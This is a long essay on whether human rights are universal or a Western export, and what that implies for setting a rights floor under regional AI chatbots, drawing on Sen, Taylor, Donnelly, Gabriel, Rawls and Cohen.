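Sen divides the modern idea of freedom into two parts, that freedom is valuable and that everyone should have it. Aristotle defended freedom but excluded women and slaves. His Indian contemporary Kautilya protected the liberty of the upper classes and accepted slavery. In the third century BC, the emperor Ashoka urged tolerance for every sect and extended it to tribal peoples in the forests. In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that no one should suffer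 interference on account of religion. Even Confucius, supposedly an authority for obedience, advised telling a prince the truth "even if it offends him". Sen concludes that Asia and the West each had parts of the modern idea before the Enlightenment, but neither had all of it.

These examples are good evidence that tolerance is not foreign to Asia. They are weaker evidence about rights, since Akbar's subjects could not hold him to his decree. His tolerance also had limits. He wanted Hindu women who had left home for Muslim lovers to be returned to their fathers by force. A selection of emperors and philosophers cannot establish what most people believed, then or now. Sen does not need to establish that, because he is disputing the claim that a whole continent's traditions exclude freedom.

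Mutua makes a narrower version of the content claim that is harder to dismiss. He argues that human rights texts lead towards one kind of state, a liberal democracy, so other cultures may adjust the rules but not their purpose. Some writers raise a similar objection to particular concepts, such as modern categories of sexual identity. Mutua is partly right, because a treaty that guarantees elections and the equality of spouses rules out some forms of government and family life.

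But any minimum standard of rights rules out some practices, and this doesn't show that those practices belong to the culture while the rights are foreign. In the earlier example, the wife who wants to take a job belongs to her culture as much as the husband who forbids it.

### Selective enforcement

Mutua mainly criticizes the story that people tell about human rights, in which a savage, usually a non-Western state or the culture behind it, abuses helpless victims until a Western saviour arrives. American University's *Rethinking Human Rights Politics* (2025) gives the example of American leaders who highlighted the plight of Afghan women to justify their policies.

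Mutua recalls that Nazi crimes prompted the modern human rights system, and that Amnesty International began in 1961 with prisoners in Europe and the United States. Western organisations later shifted their attention to poorer countries. Mutua accepts that dictators there gave them good reason to do so, but faults the organisations for doing so little about racial minorities and the poor in the West. Rosalyn Higgins, a former member of the UN committee that monitors the civil and political covenant, wrote that liberal democracies, too, often gave the impression that the covenant was not really meant for them.

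Double standards can also protect the guilty. Mutua suggests that Serbs may have sympathised with Slobodan Milošević, an indicted war criminal, because they felt the West had stigmatised him.

Sen replies that the rights in dispute belong to Asians, who do not lose them because of Western guilt. Sen also doubted that Western governments had pushed very hard, given how often they put trade first. People who complain about selective enforcement usually assume that the standard is sound. Someone who objects that the police stop only black drivers for speeding is not arguing against speed limits. The governments at Bangkok reasoned the same way when they condemned double standards and called for "non-selectivity".

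### AI companies as exporters of values

*Decolonial AI*, by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, compares technology corporations to *metropoles*, the centres of colonial power, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. It criticises early ethical guidelines for AI because they did not address whose values they represented. But it also warns that this framing can reduce real lives to "West and the rest". The paper describes several ways to decolonise knowledge, including rejecting imitation of the West, adding neglected traditions to what people already know, and asking whose interests science serves. Only the first is in obvious tension with a universal minimum standard of rights.

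*Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) applies the argument to the training of language models. Colonial rulers altered the beliefs and values of the people they governed. Varshney argues that a model provider does something similar if it treats Western ethics as universally correct and leaves no room for other views, which Varshney calls "moral absolutism". Varshney proposes openness as a remedy. For example, Jacaranda Health further trained the openly available model Llama 2 on Swahili text and tuned it to answer questions about health and farming in East Africa. Varshney also suggests drawing on *viśeṣa-dharma*, a Hindu concept of right and wrong that depends on context.

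Varshney works for IBM, which has a commercial interest in open models. The Jacaranda example shows that a local organisation can adapt a model to its language and needs, but it does not show that its users needed different morals. Context-specific duty is also an awkward remedy, because Hindu tradition has long attached such duties to caste and sex, and the covenants forbid discrimination on both grounds. The same tradition also recognises *sādhāraṇa-dharma*, duties common to everyone. Whoever adapts an open model, possibly a government ministry, chooses its values.

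The complaint about consent is still serious. A state joins a covenant by a public act, but no country ratifies a chatbot's default values, which a company can change overnight. Those defaults come from training text, raters' preferences and company policy, so they are not the same as human rights. A universalist can therefore object as strongly as any decolonial critic when a company presents American habits as universal norms.

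It is harder to say whose consent would solve the problem. Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, warn against treating groups such as "Global South users" as blocks with fixed preferences. A well-paid technology worker and a content moderator with insecure work in the same country may want very different things from AI. Zhang and Lu would give more say to the people most exposed to harm, such as the contractors in Kenya who may earn less than $2 an hour reviewing material for AI companies, but they offer no procedure for doing so.

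In *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) propose a more practical approach, *vernacularization*, a term they borrow from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. In vernacularization, a community takes up a norm it finds useful and reworks it for its own life, rather than receiving a version that specialists have translated into local terms. Their example is education. Schools accept more supervision than adults would tolerate elsewhere, yet pupils need room to make mistakes without wider exposure, so a general list of AI's privacy harms needs reworking for schools.

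A developer could use this approach for a regional chatbot by asking local women's groups and lawyers to write the examples of equal treatment in marriage. But whoever claims to speak for the community could rework the right until nothing remains of it, so someone would have to compare the local version with the original.

### Does the critique undermine itself?

Defenders of universal rights reply that the self-determination critique itself relies on a universal right. If foreign companies wrong a people by choosing its values, the choice is wrong even if the companies' own culture approves of it. The Bangkok governments called self-determination "a universal right". The 1947 statement argued that all values are relative, then demanded "world-wide standards of freedom and justice".

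This answer works against thoroughgoing relativism, the view that no norm binds people whose culture has not accepted it. If an empire's traditions glorify conquest, then on this view self-determination does not bind it, and its subjects can say that they hate its rule but not that it wrongs them. It doesn't help relativists to say that we have no way to rank cultures, since that is no more a reason to respect every culture than to respect none. A relativist who drops the complaint is consistent but has no moral objection to what AI companies do.

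A critic could instead accept self-determination as the only universal norm. This is consistent, but it is hard to explain why a people's control over its affairs should matter if its members' control does not. If the members do matter, they need at least some individual rights, such as the freedom to speak and take part in decisions. The Bangkok governments avoided this implication by applying self-determination to peoples under colonial or foreign rule and adding that no one should use it to undermine the sovereignty of states. Self-determination in this form protects a government from foreigners but gives little protection to a minority inside its borders.

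Mutua is not a relativist, however, and writes that "a certain degree of human universality is inevitable and desirable", and wants all cultures to contribute to a new body of rights. The charge of self-contradiction does not apply to that position, or to complaints that colonised peoples were not represented in 1948 and that powerful states escape scrutiny. A belief in universal standards can be a person's reason for making those complaints.

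Such complaints are reasons to change how people write and enforce a floor. A company that wrote one without consulting the people who use its chatbots should consult them and be ready to revise it, and a company that applies its floor only abroad should apply it at home too. Neither failing entitles a government to remove the norm that spouses are equal from its regional chatbot. A critic who wants it removed has to argue that the norm itself is wrong.

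## Universalist arguments for a floor under every region's AI

Even if human rights are not a Western export, universalists still have to explain why these rights should bind people who never accepted them, and why every regional chatbot should respect them. They have three main arguments: people with very different beliefs already agree on many norms, modern life exposes everyone to similar dangers, and every region contains people who need protection from its majority. None of these arguments requires proof that a single morality is true.

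### Agreement on norms without agreement on reasons

An *overlapping consensus* is agreement on the same norms by people who hold them for different reasons. The term comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked how citizens divided by religion and philosophy could live under shared principles of justice. He argued that they need to agree only on political principles. A Muslim and a Marxist may accept the same principle even if each thinks the other's reasons for it are wrong.

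The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain had expressed a similar idea in the 1940s. Lewis recounts that when someone asked how people had agreed on the rights in the UDHR, Maritain replied that they could agree "provided no one asks us why". Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, quotes a passage in which Maritain is certain that his justification of human rights is the only one with a firm foundation in truth, but he could still agree in practice with people who were equally certain of theirs.

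The story of a UNESCO committee of philosophers has been exaggerated in retelling, and some writers credit the committee with finding that human rights are universal. *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary* traces one influential account of the committee mainly to a single book, which UNESCO itself published in 1949 with an introduction by Maritain. The delegates' article-by-article votes on the UDHR are better evidence that people with different philosophies could accept one list.

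Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, extended Rawls's idea to the whole world. In an *unforced consensus*, countries, religions and civilisations would agree on norms of conduct, each for its own reasons, and accept their deeper disagreements. Taylor thought this possible but doubted that everyone would want to express the norms as rights. A law against killing applies to everyone, but a right to life also gives its holder a role in enforcing that law and, in principle, the power to waive its protection. Taylor argues that such rights have played a larger part in Europe than elsewhere since the Middle Ages. A country might adopt them as a legal device without the Western philosophy of the individual that grew up around them, or adopt the philosophy without the legal device, though Taylor suspected that both would need to change.

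An overlapping consensus can break down over whether a right can be waived. Suppose one group thinks killing is wrong because life belongs to God, and another because each person's life is her own. They will agree about almost every murder. But if a dying patient asks a doctor to end her life, the second group may think she can waive the protection, while the first will not. Nobody can settle that case without asking Maritain's forbidden question of why killing is wrong. The consensus is therefore more secure on matters like torture, where the different reasons lead to the same verdict, than on cases like this one, where they may not.

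Chatbot users will certainly ask why they should accept a shared standard. Unlike a declaration, a chatbot can give each user reasons from a tradition that the user accepts. It could explain why torture is wrong to one person in Buddhist terms and to another in Catholic terms. The answers would differ but uphold the same standard, provided that the chatbot described both traditions accurately and did not invent doctrine to win someone over.

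### Buddhist and Islamic arguments for rights

Taylor's example of such a tradition was Buddhism. Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), a summary of Taylor's talk at a workshop in Bangkok, reports that Buddhist reverence for life supports human life and dignity much as Western humanism does, but on a very different philosophical basis. The Thai thinker Sulak Sivaraksa gives a fuller version in Carnegie Council's *Sources of Human Rights in Asian Cultures* (1996). He grants that classical Buddhist texts speak of duties rather than rights, but infers the values behind human rights from three principles, *dana* (generosity), *sila* (which he explains as not exploiting oneself or others) and *bhavana* (cultivating peace within the mind). A duty not to exploit people is close to a claim by those people not to be exploited, but Sivaraksa takes that step himself rather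 than finding it in the classical texts.

Other Thai traditions support the opposite view. Carnegie Council's *Authoritarian Culture and the Struggle for Human Rights in Thailand* (1995) describes how belief in divine kingship, combined with absolute monarchy, made authoritarianism the dominant political culture of ancient Thai society. That culture survives alongside a modern culture of democracy and human rights, which drew on a Thai translation of the American Constitution and a lawyer's textbook on administrative law. A developer who wants to give a chatbot "Thai values" would have to choose between these traditions or present both.

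Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese legal scholar, argues for human rights from within Islam. Jurists in the early Muslim centuries developed Sharia by interpreting scripture, and An-Na'im thinks Muslims today may reinterpret it. Like his teacher Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, he gives priority to the Quran's earlier verses, from Mecca, which address all people as equals. The jurists gave priority to later verses, from Medina, and derived unequal rules for women and non-Muslims from them. A Muslim who accepts An-Na'im's reading has an Islamic reason to support the equality of spouses.

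Many Muslims reject that reading, so it shows only that a consensus is possible, not that one exists. An-Na'im's method accounts for this disagreement by calling for "internal discourse" within each culture as well as dialogue between cultures, as Carnegie Council reports. Internal discourse can be dangerous, as it was for Taha, whom Sudan's government executed in 1985.

Some appeals to Islamic law need no new reading of scripture. Malaysian authorities arrested Ashaari Muhammad, the founder of the religious group Al-Arqam, and held him without charge or trial. *Minority Rights* quotes the objection that the government had failed to meet Sharia's own standards of legality. A chatbot that gave a Malaysian user only the government's position would leave out an argument against it from the user's own tradition.

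Taylor was more cautious about rights that a culture does not readily accommodate, such as gender equality. He advised campaigners not to present them as a radical break with the past, because this could provoke a fundamentalist backlash. A chatbot could reasonably follow this advice by mentioning local reformers before it cites a treaty. But his advice is about how to present a right, so it does not support a regional version that leaves the right out. And where equality would be a break with the past, a truthful chatbot would have to say so.

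### Donnelly's "relative universality"

Jack Donnelly, an American political scientist, bases the universalist case on shared dangers. In *The Relative Universality of Human Rights* (2007), he begins by conceding that traditional Asian, African, Islamic and Western societies all lacked the concept of equal rights that people hold simply because they are human. Many societies limited their rulers through divine command or custom, but these limits gave subjects no rights to use against an unjust king. This is compatible with Sen's examples from Indian history, since Sen claimed only that parts of the modern idea existed there.

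According to Donnelly, the idea of human rights arose in early modern Europe because markets and centralised states were growing stronger and breaking up the communities that had given people mutual support. Families and individuals then faced economic and political threats with much less protection. They tried many remedies, including appeals to scripture and tradition, and claims to equal rights became increasingly central. Markets and bureaucratic states have since spread almost everywhere and brought the same threats, such as officials who can jail critics without trial.

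Donnelly concludes that human rights are the best protection yet devised against these threats. Their universality is *relative* because it depends on modern conditions, and it might end if those conditions did. Donnelly agrees that a rival system that protected people as well would deserve serious attention, but thinks the proposed rivals usually exist only in theory.

People can check this argument against history. Some of the best evidence is Sen's observation that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. In China, between 23 million and 30 million people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961. Sen's explanation is that voters and journalists pressure governments to act. This is a good reason to think that political rights protect people in poor countries as well as rich ones. It is much weaker evidence for other rights in the UDHR,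 such as equality in marriage, which need their own support.

Goodhart (2008), in *Neither Relative nor Universal*, objects that Donnelly's list of threats is too short. Husbands, parents, landowners and religious authorities also dominate people, and did so long before modern states existed. Goodhart's broader account is better because it covers the earlier example of a woman whose husband forbids her to take a job, where the first threat comes from the husband. Donnelly could reply that the husband's power partly comes from the state, because in two of the three countries he can ask a court to stop her, but that reply doesn't cover a husband who locks the door instead of going to court.

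Goodhart also thinks defenders of human rights should stop trying to prove them universal. On this view, rights are legitimate because they appeal to people who face domination and have no better way to resist it. A floor for AI could rest on the same basis, and it would then matter a great deal whether users in each region wanted what the floor protected.

### Protecting people who disagree with the majority

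Not everyone in a region shares the values attributed to it. Even the sources that governments cite can support conflicting values. Defenders of "Asian values" praise both loyalty to family and obedience to the state, but Sen retells a story in which the two conflict. A governor boasts to Confucius of a man so upright that he denounced his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, an upright son covers up for his father.

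Donnelly adds that relativists often confuse what people value with what someone has forced them to tolerate. A chatbot fitted to the majority view can repeat that mistake to the people it harms. A floor would at least preserve their access to the norm. The floor cannot depend on the local majority's approval, because a minority needs protection most when the majority refuses to give it. The same floor would protect a religious conservative in a liberal country.

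This is difficult to reconcile with the first argument. If human rights are legitimate because people agree on them, it is hard to see why they should bind a country where most people do not. One answer is that the agreement has to hold across traditions, but need not include a majority in every country on every question. Another is that people's silence under a repressive government does not show that they reject human rights or support the government. At the Bangkok workshop, Donald Emmerson pointed out that Taylor's proposal assumed a liberal democratic setting, and that authoritarian states leave little room for reaching a consensus. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Unforced Consensus and Dialogue Modes of Human Rights Understanding* (1997) asks a related question, which is who should take part in the dialogue.

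A consensus is unforced only if people are free to refuse it, so reaching one requires some freedom to speak and take part. Critics can fairly say that this builds a liberal conclusion into the procedure, though it builds in only part of one, because people could speak freely and still reach conservative conclusions about marriage or religion.

### Gabriel's proposal for AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, brought these ideas into AI alignment in January 2020. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argued that developers should look for principles that people with different reasonable beliefs could accept, rather than try to identify the true morality and build it into their systems. Even if developers found the true morality, they could not persuade everyone else of it, so they would be imposing their values. Gabriel discussed three ways to find acceptable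 principles: an overlapping consensus, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be, and methods such as voting. Gabriel thought human rights were a particularly promising basis for an overlapping consensus because they have wide international support and justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* also considers letting each society's own principles of justice govern its AI, and gives three reasons why this would not be enough:

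- Some societies support oppressive practices, and ruling a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there.
- Groups with different but decent moral views still come into conflict, so they need some broader agreement.
- Advanced AI may be a global technology that is hard to divide by country.

The third reason has weakened since 2020. The Qatari filter is one example of cheap localization, and *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small open model separately for each of five countries. But cheap localization makes the first reason more urgent, since even a poor government can now afford to localize a model.

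One of Gabriel's doubts about the proposal was the familiar problem that human rights mainly bind states rather than software. If digital technology creates new threats, people may also need protections they never had to claim against a state. Donnelly's argument would support adding these protections, because it ties rights to the dangers people commonly face.

Gabriel also looked for a consensus in codes of AI ethics. A 2019 review of 84 codes found that they were converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the meaning of these principles varied between codes. "Fairness" might mean only that a system is free of bias, or also that its benefits go to those who need them. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. For these reasons, *Artificial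 Intelligence, Values and Alignment* concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature".

Those objections apply less strongly to human rights treaties than to company codes. Governments from every region negotiated the treaties, and courts and UN committees have spent decades interpreting them. Many disputes remain over what the treaties mean, but people have argued many of them publicly and on the record, so a developer has far more to work from than the word "fairness".

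### Alignment research since 2020

LaCroix (2026) develops Gabriel's concern with disagreement in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, which argues that it makes little sense to call a system aligned without specifying for whom. Developers, users, regulators and other affected people want different things. A regional chatbot could do exactly what a ministry ordered and still be misaligned for the citizens who use it. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a problem of governance and wants institutions through which affected communities can contest decisions. Such institutions would help dissenters, but a floor would still matter because it limits what people can lose even when the process is fair.

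Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, favours many legitimate centres of oversight over a single "moral chokepoint". It rejects the relativist view that a system should satisfy any preference, and wants users and communities to choose their own goals for AI. But users and their communities can disagree. If a village wants its chatbot to teach wives obedience and one of the wives wants advice about a job, someone has to decide whose choice counts. The dissenters' argument clearly favours her choice, at least where her rights are at stake.

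### What treaties and surveys show about public support

Donnelly accepts that agreement on human rights treaties is largely among elites, and that weak states may endorse norms to please strong ones. He replies that opposition movements increasingly use the language of human rights, and that even hypocrisy is a sign that a norm is attractive. He also suggests that ordinary people in most cultures, after considerable reflection, would produce a list much like the UDHR. The language of opposition movements is good evidence about activists, but the suggestion about ordinary people is a guess, because people rarely reflect on rights that much.

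The Integrated Values Survey combines answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, with nationally representative samples that typically include at least 1,200 people. It asks, for example, whether children should learn independence or obedience, and how important family, work and leisure are. Agarwal and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could use a person's answers to identify their country from among five 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Values therefore do differ between countries, but not necessarily on human rights, since parents who value obedience may oppose torture as strongly as parents who value independence.

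A survey of support for human rights would need more specific questions. Almost anyone can approve of "equality", but fewer may agree that a wife can take a job against her husband's wishes. Goodhart notes that agreement tends to narrow as a right becomes more specific. A regional chatbot has to answer the specific question, so its developer could not infer from high support for the general principle how many people agree with the answer.

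Even well-worded surveys have limits. People may not answer honestly where criticizing the government is dangerous. Someone who has had few opportunities may also learn to expect little, a problem Gabriel raises, citing Sen. A woman who tells an interviewer that she accepts her husband's authority may mean it, or may never have had a realistic alternative. Surveys also cannot show that a popular norm is right.

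Developers can also lose dissenting views when they turn a survey into training data. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to convert the answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 training examples, and largely preserved the variety of views within the countries they checked. But they produced one model per country and scored each on how close its average answers came to a national profile from a separate study of middle managers. Their fine-tuning reduced this gap by up to 27.7% compared with other methods.

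The researchers also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. They chose this wording because such small groups could not represent a nation's personal opinions. The wording is a sensible way to measure typicality, but raters who follow it should reject a dissenter's answer even when they agree with it. A developer who fine-tuned a chatbot this way would need a separate test for answers that are typical of a country but violate someone's rights.

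## Minimal and thick lists of human rights as floors

Testing whether an answer violates someone's rights requires a list of rights, and the available lists differ greatly in length. A *minimal list* includes only the gravest wrongs, such as murder, torture and slavery. A *thick list* adds civil, political, social and equality rights. The woman in the earlier example, whose husband forbids her to take a job, could rely on a thick list, but a minimal one might not cover her case.

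### Five candidate lists

The civil and political covenant contains a ready-made short list. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state may temporarily suspend some of its obligations. The CCPR Centre's *Non-derogable rights under the ICCPR* sets out the rights that it may never suspend:

- the right to life
- freedom from torture and cruel treatment, which includes medical experiments without consent
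- freedom from slavery and servitude
- freedom from prison for failing to fulfil a contract
- freedom from punishment under a law passed after the act
- recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

*General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, explains that some rights are on the covenant's list of rights that can't be suspended only because no emergency could make suspending them necessary. Jailing people over broken contracts, for example, doesn't help a country survive a war. The committee also holds that no emergency excuses taking hostages, punishing people collectively or abandoning the presumption of innocence, though the list mentions none of these. It therefore rejects reading the list as a ranking of the gravest wrongs. The list also omits the general ban on discrimination.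 Emergency measures still may not discriminate solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin, but political opinion is not among these grounds.

Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, gave a different short list: life, including security and the means of subsistence; freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation; personal property; enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion, though not necessarily equal liberty for every faith; and formal equality, which means treating similar cases alike. In a footnote, however, Rawls accepts articles 3 to 18 of the UDHR as human rights proper, "pending certain questions of interpretation". Those articles include the ban on arbitrary arrest and the equal rights of spouses, which are not in the main list, but not free expression, assembly or voting, which come in articles 19 to 21.

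In *Security and Subsistence*, a chapter of his 1980 book *Basic Rights*, the American philosopher Henry Shue asked which rights people need in order to enjoy any others. One is physical security, which means freedom from murder, torture, mayhem, rape and assault. Another is subsistence, which means clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. Someone who is starving, or who expects to be beaten at the polling station, can make little use of a right to vote. Shue also counted some liberties as basic.

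The UDHR is the obvious example of a thick list. Articles 3 to 21 mainly concern civil and political rights, and articles 22 to 27 concern economic, social and cultural rights. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses this division to test models.

A still thicker list adds later treaties that specify what equality requires for particular groups. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) includes among the core instruments the conventions on racial discrimination (1965), discrimination against women (1979), the rights of children (1989) and the rights of people with disabilities (2006). The women's convention gives husband and wife the same right to choose a profession and occupation, so it applies to the wife's question more directly than anything in the UDHR.

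### What the lists were for

These lists differ in length in large part because people drew them up for different purposes, none of which involved chatbots.

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls uses a list of human rights to decide when outsiders may interfere with a society. A society that honours the listed rights is safe from forceful intervention, whether by sanctions or, in grave cases, by war. Rawls had good reason to keep the list short, since unequal pay, however unjust, does not justify bombing a country. That reason doesn't apply to a chatbot that tells a woman about equal pay, because giving her information is not forceful intervention.

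Rawls's own example supports giving her the information. He imagines Kazanistan, a Muslim country that is "decent" but not liberal. Only Muslims may hold its highest offices, but officials must listen to dissenters and give them reasoned replies, and dissent has already led to important reforms in women's rights. A chatbot that hid the arguments for those reforms would weaken the dissent that makes Kazanistan decent.

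A defender of the short list could point out that toleration, for Rawls, means more than refraining from military force. Liberal peoples should also treat decent peoples as equals, because contempt on one side breeds resentment on the other. Katzer (2022), in *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples*, argues that the value of self-determination best explains what is on the list. A foreign company whose chatbot lectured every user in Kazanistan on liberal equality might well show the contempt that Rawls feared. That is a reason not to lecture people, but a poor reason to refuse to answer a resident who asks.

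The covenant's list has the even narrower purpose of limiting what a government may do while the life of the nation is in danger. At other times, the rest of the covenant also applies in full. A developer who used the list as a complete floor would be applying an emergency standard in ordinary times.

Shue prioritized security and subsistence as "basic" because other rights depend on them, but he kept those other rights. The UDHR, by contrast, is too demanding as a floor, since the General Assembly proclaimed it as a standard for countries to work towards. Some of its articles require institutions that no chatbot can provide, such as a system of social security.

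### Cohen on two kinds of minimalism

The usual argument for a short list starts from disagreement. Michael Ignatieff, a Canadian writer on human rights, argued that rights can suit many ways of life only if they are minimal, and proposed focusing on bodily security as "the most we can hope for". Cohen (2004) replied in *Minimalism About Human Rights* that this argument conflates two different ideas.

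*Substantive minimalism* is the view that human rights mainly protect people from physical attack. *Justificatory minimalism* is the view that people should state and defend human rights without tying them to any one religion or philosophy, much as Maritain recommended. Someone can accept justificatory minimalism and still defend a long list of rights.

The two seem to go together because of an assumption that people find shared norms by taking each tradition as it stands and looking for the overlap. Cohen grants that such a search might well turn up little beyond bodily security. It would also be hard, since every tradition has rival versions. Cohen would have people first work out reasonable standards for all political societies, then leave it to each tradition's adherents to see whether its own ideas can support them.

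The Catholic Church once taught that error has no rights, so a person who held false beliefs had no right to spread them. At the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s, it reinterpreted its long-standing idea of human dignity and embraced religious toleration as a matter of principle. A list of rights based on the overlap between traditions in 1948 would have left out religious freedom because of the Church's position, and would have been out of date within twenty years.

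Cohen sketches a similar route from Confucianism to human rights. The classical Confucian texts have no concept of human rights, but they give people serious duties to their families and rulers. Nobody can reliably fulfil those duties while being tortured, or without food or education. People can therefore demand protection because they need it to fulfil their duties, without thinking of themselves as people who freely choose their own ends.

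Cohen grounds human rights in the thin idea that a political society must treat everyone under its rule as a member, which means giving their interests due consideration. This idea supports rights to education, work and some say in public decisions, because a person without them hardly counts as a member. It does not support everything that liberals want, such as a human right to democracy. In *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?*, Cohen argues that justice requires democracy but human rights, which are only a subset of what justice requires, do not. On this view, an Islamic democracy that restricted who could hold office might be unjust without violating human rights.

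I think Cohen's argument succeeds against Ignatieff's, but it is easy to overstate what follows.

 

A tradition that could come to support a right may take decades to do so, but a developer has to release a chatbot now. Membership is also open to dispute. A government might say that wives are members whose husbands speak for their interests. Rawls suggests a useful check on such claims, drawing most of an oppressed group's representatives from the people whose rights have been violated.

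### Three duties for a model

A list of rights does not tell a developer what a model must do about them. Lawyers divide a state's duties into respecting, protecting and fulfilling rights. A chatbot has no police or budget, so a floor could place three narrower duties on it:

- *Not helping* means refusing to assist someone in violating a right.
- *Not denying* means never telling users that a right does not exist in international law when it does.
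- *Informing* means telling people about a right when they ask, or when their question turns on it.

The floors that companies write mostly list what a model must refuse to do. OpenAI's red lines for every deployment also cover genocide, torture and forced labour, so they are close to a minimal list of human rights. They mainly limit what a model may help with, so a model could respect all of them and still tell a worker nothing about trade unions.

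The duty not to deny that a right exists is the easiest one for people who dislike the right to accept, because a chatbot can report that the women's convention exists without endorsing any of it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a floor that would cover this duty without a list of rights. Models should be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and values could vary only where they respect that floor. Accuracy and honesty would stop a chatbot from telling the wife that no treaty supports her. Lawfulness is a weaker substitute for rights, because if it means only local law, a chatbot could help police arrest a critic wherever criticism is a crime. A developer who also included international law would still need a list of rights.

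Informing people of their rights demands the most of a model. Nickel (2021), in *Linkage Arguments For and Against Rights*, points out that people whose rights are violated may not know they have those rights, but a model has to know the law to explain it. Thais and colleagues gave three leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, realistic cases about the right to water. The models scored about 50–57% overall, and on questions with fixed answers they did worst at detecting that someone had breached an obligation. Earlier research on legal AI found that models recall law much more reliably than they apply it. A chatbot is therefore less likely to be wrong when telling a user that a right exists than when judging whether her landlord or government has violated it.

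### Six requests against three lists

The table applies all three duties to six requests. "Permits" means the list gives the chatbot no reason to act otherwise, and "leaves open" means the answer depends on further facts or a disputed reading.

| Request | Rights that states may never suspend | Rawls's list | UDHR with equality treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farm manager wants a scheme to stop workers leaving until they repay a debt | Forbids helping, as this is servitude | Forbids helping, as this is close to serfdom | Forbids helping |
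| A police officer wants help tracking a peaceful dissident | Leaves open, unless torture or killing is likely | Leaves open in the main text, but the footnote includes the ban on arbitrary arrest | Forbids helping |
| An employer wants a job advert for men only | Permits | Permits, as rights at work are not on the list | Forbids helping, unless the job genuinely requires a man |
| A student wants an essay defending flogging | Permits the essay, but forbids denying the ban on cruel punishment | Same answer, if the footnote counts | Same answer, and free expression supports the student |
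| A worker asks how to form a union | Permits silence | Permits silence | Forbids silence |
| A wife asks whether any treaty supports her taking a job that her husband forbids | Permits silence | Leaves open, as only the footnote includes equality in marriage | Forbids silence |

All three lists condemn the farm manager's scheme. The dissident's case is harder for defenders of short lists, since most people would expect any floor to protect him. The UN Human Rights Committee says that no emergency excuses arbitrary detention, but a developer who copied only the seven listed rights would miss this rule.

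A longer list of rights does not always lead an AI to refuse more requests. Article 19 of the UDHR, which protects freedom of expression, gives a student a reason to expect help with an essay defending flogging, since the essay does not subject anyone to it. If a judge asked for help drafting a ruling that sentences someone to flogging, every list that bans cruel punishment would count against helping.

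The table also makes the thick list look more settled than it is. Simpson (2021), in *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights*, argues that a theory of human rights should give determinate answers, and that this favours a minimal one. Some evidence for the worry comes from Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, who wrote 1,124 questions covering all thirty articles of the UDHR and judged the answers of four chatbots. Several of their verdicts are open to challenge:

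- Three chatbots agreed that police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily on the basis of crime statistics. The researchers marked this as a violation of article 2, because heavier patrols produce more arrests, which then seem to justify the patrols. That may well happen, but it is a claim about the effects of policing, and the article's wording doesn't settle it.
- Two chatbots supported detaining someone who had made credible public death threats. The researchers said that article 9 prohibits detention for anticipated conduct. The article actually prohibits "arbitrary" detention, and a death threat is itself an act that many countries punish.
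- ChatGPT said that a state could accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments. The researchers replied that consent has no legal standing here. But the covenant bans experiments without free consent, so the real dispute is whether a condemned prisoner can consent freely.

The researchers agreed with each other on 82% of a sample of 270 answers. This is respectable, but only two people did the judging, and they had also written the questions. Lawyers from different legal traditions might agree less.

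The prisoner's case also counts against Simpson, because the ban on experiments without consent is on the covenant's shortest list. People still have to argue about the articles on a short list, even though there are fewer of them.

### Are human rights indivisible?

Supporters of thick lists often say that human rights can't be reduced to an essential few because they are indivisible. In 1968, a UN conference in Tehran proclaimed that civil and political rights can't be fully realised without economic, social and cultural rights.

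Shue's case for subsistence is a well-known example of the reasoning behind this, which Nickel calls a *linkage argument*. It starts from a right the listener already accepts, such as the right to vote, and adds the premise that nobody can fully realise that right without another one, such as the right to subsistence. Anyone who wants an end has a strong reason to want the necessary means, so the listener has a strong reason to accept subsistence as well. The argument doesn't depend on a shared philosophy, so it appeals to people who disagree about why anyone has rights.

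The argument's weak point is its claim that one right is necessary for another. Nickel thinks that fair trials are indispensable to free speech and assembly, because a government that can jail people without trial can easily silence its critics. Free schooling greatly helps political participation but may not be indispensable to it. The strength of the link also depends on how well a country realises the supporting right. For example, school meals that reach only a few hungry children will do little for education. Linkage arguments are therefore much weaker in countries that realise most rights poorly, where many people most need a floor.

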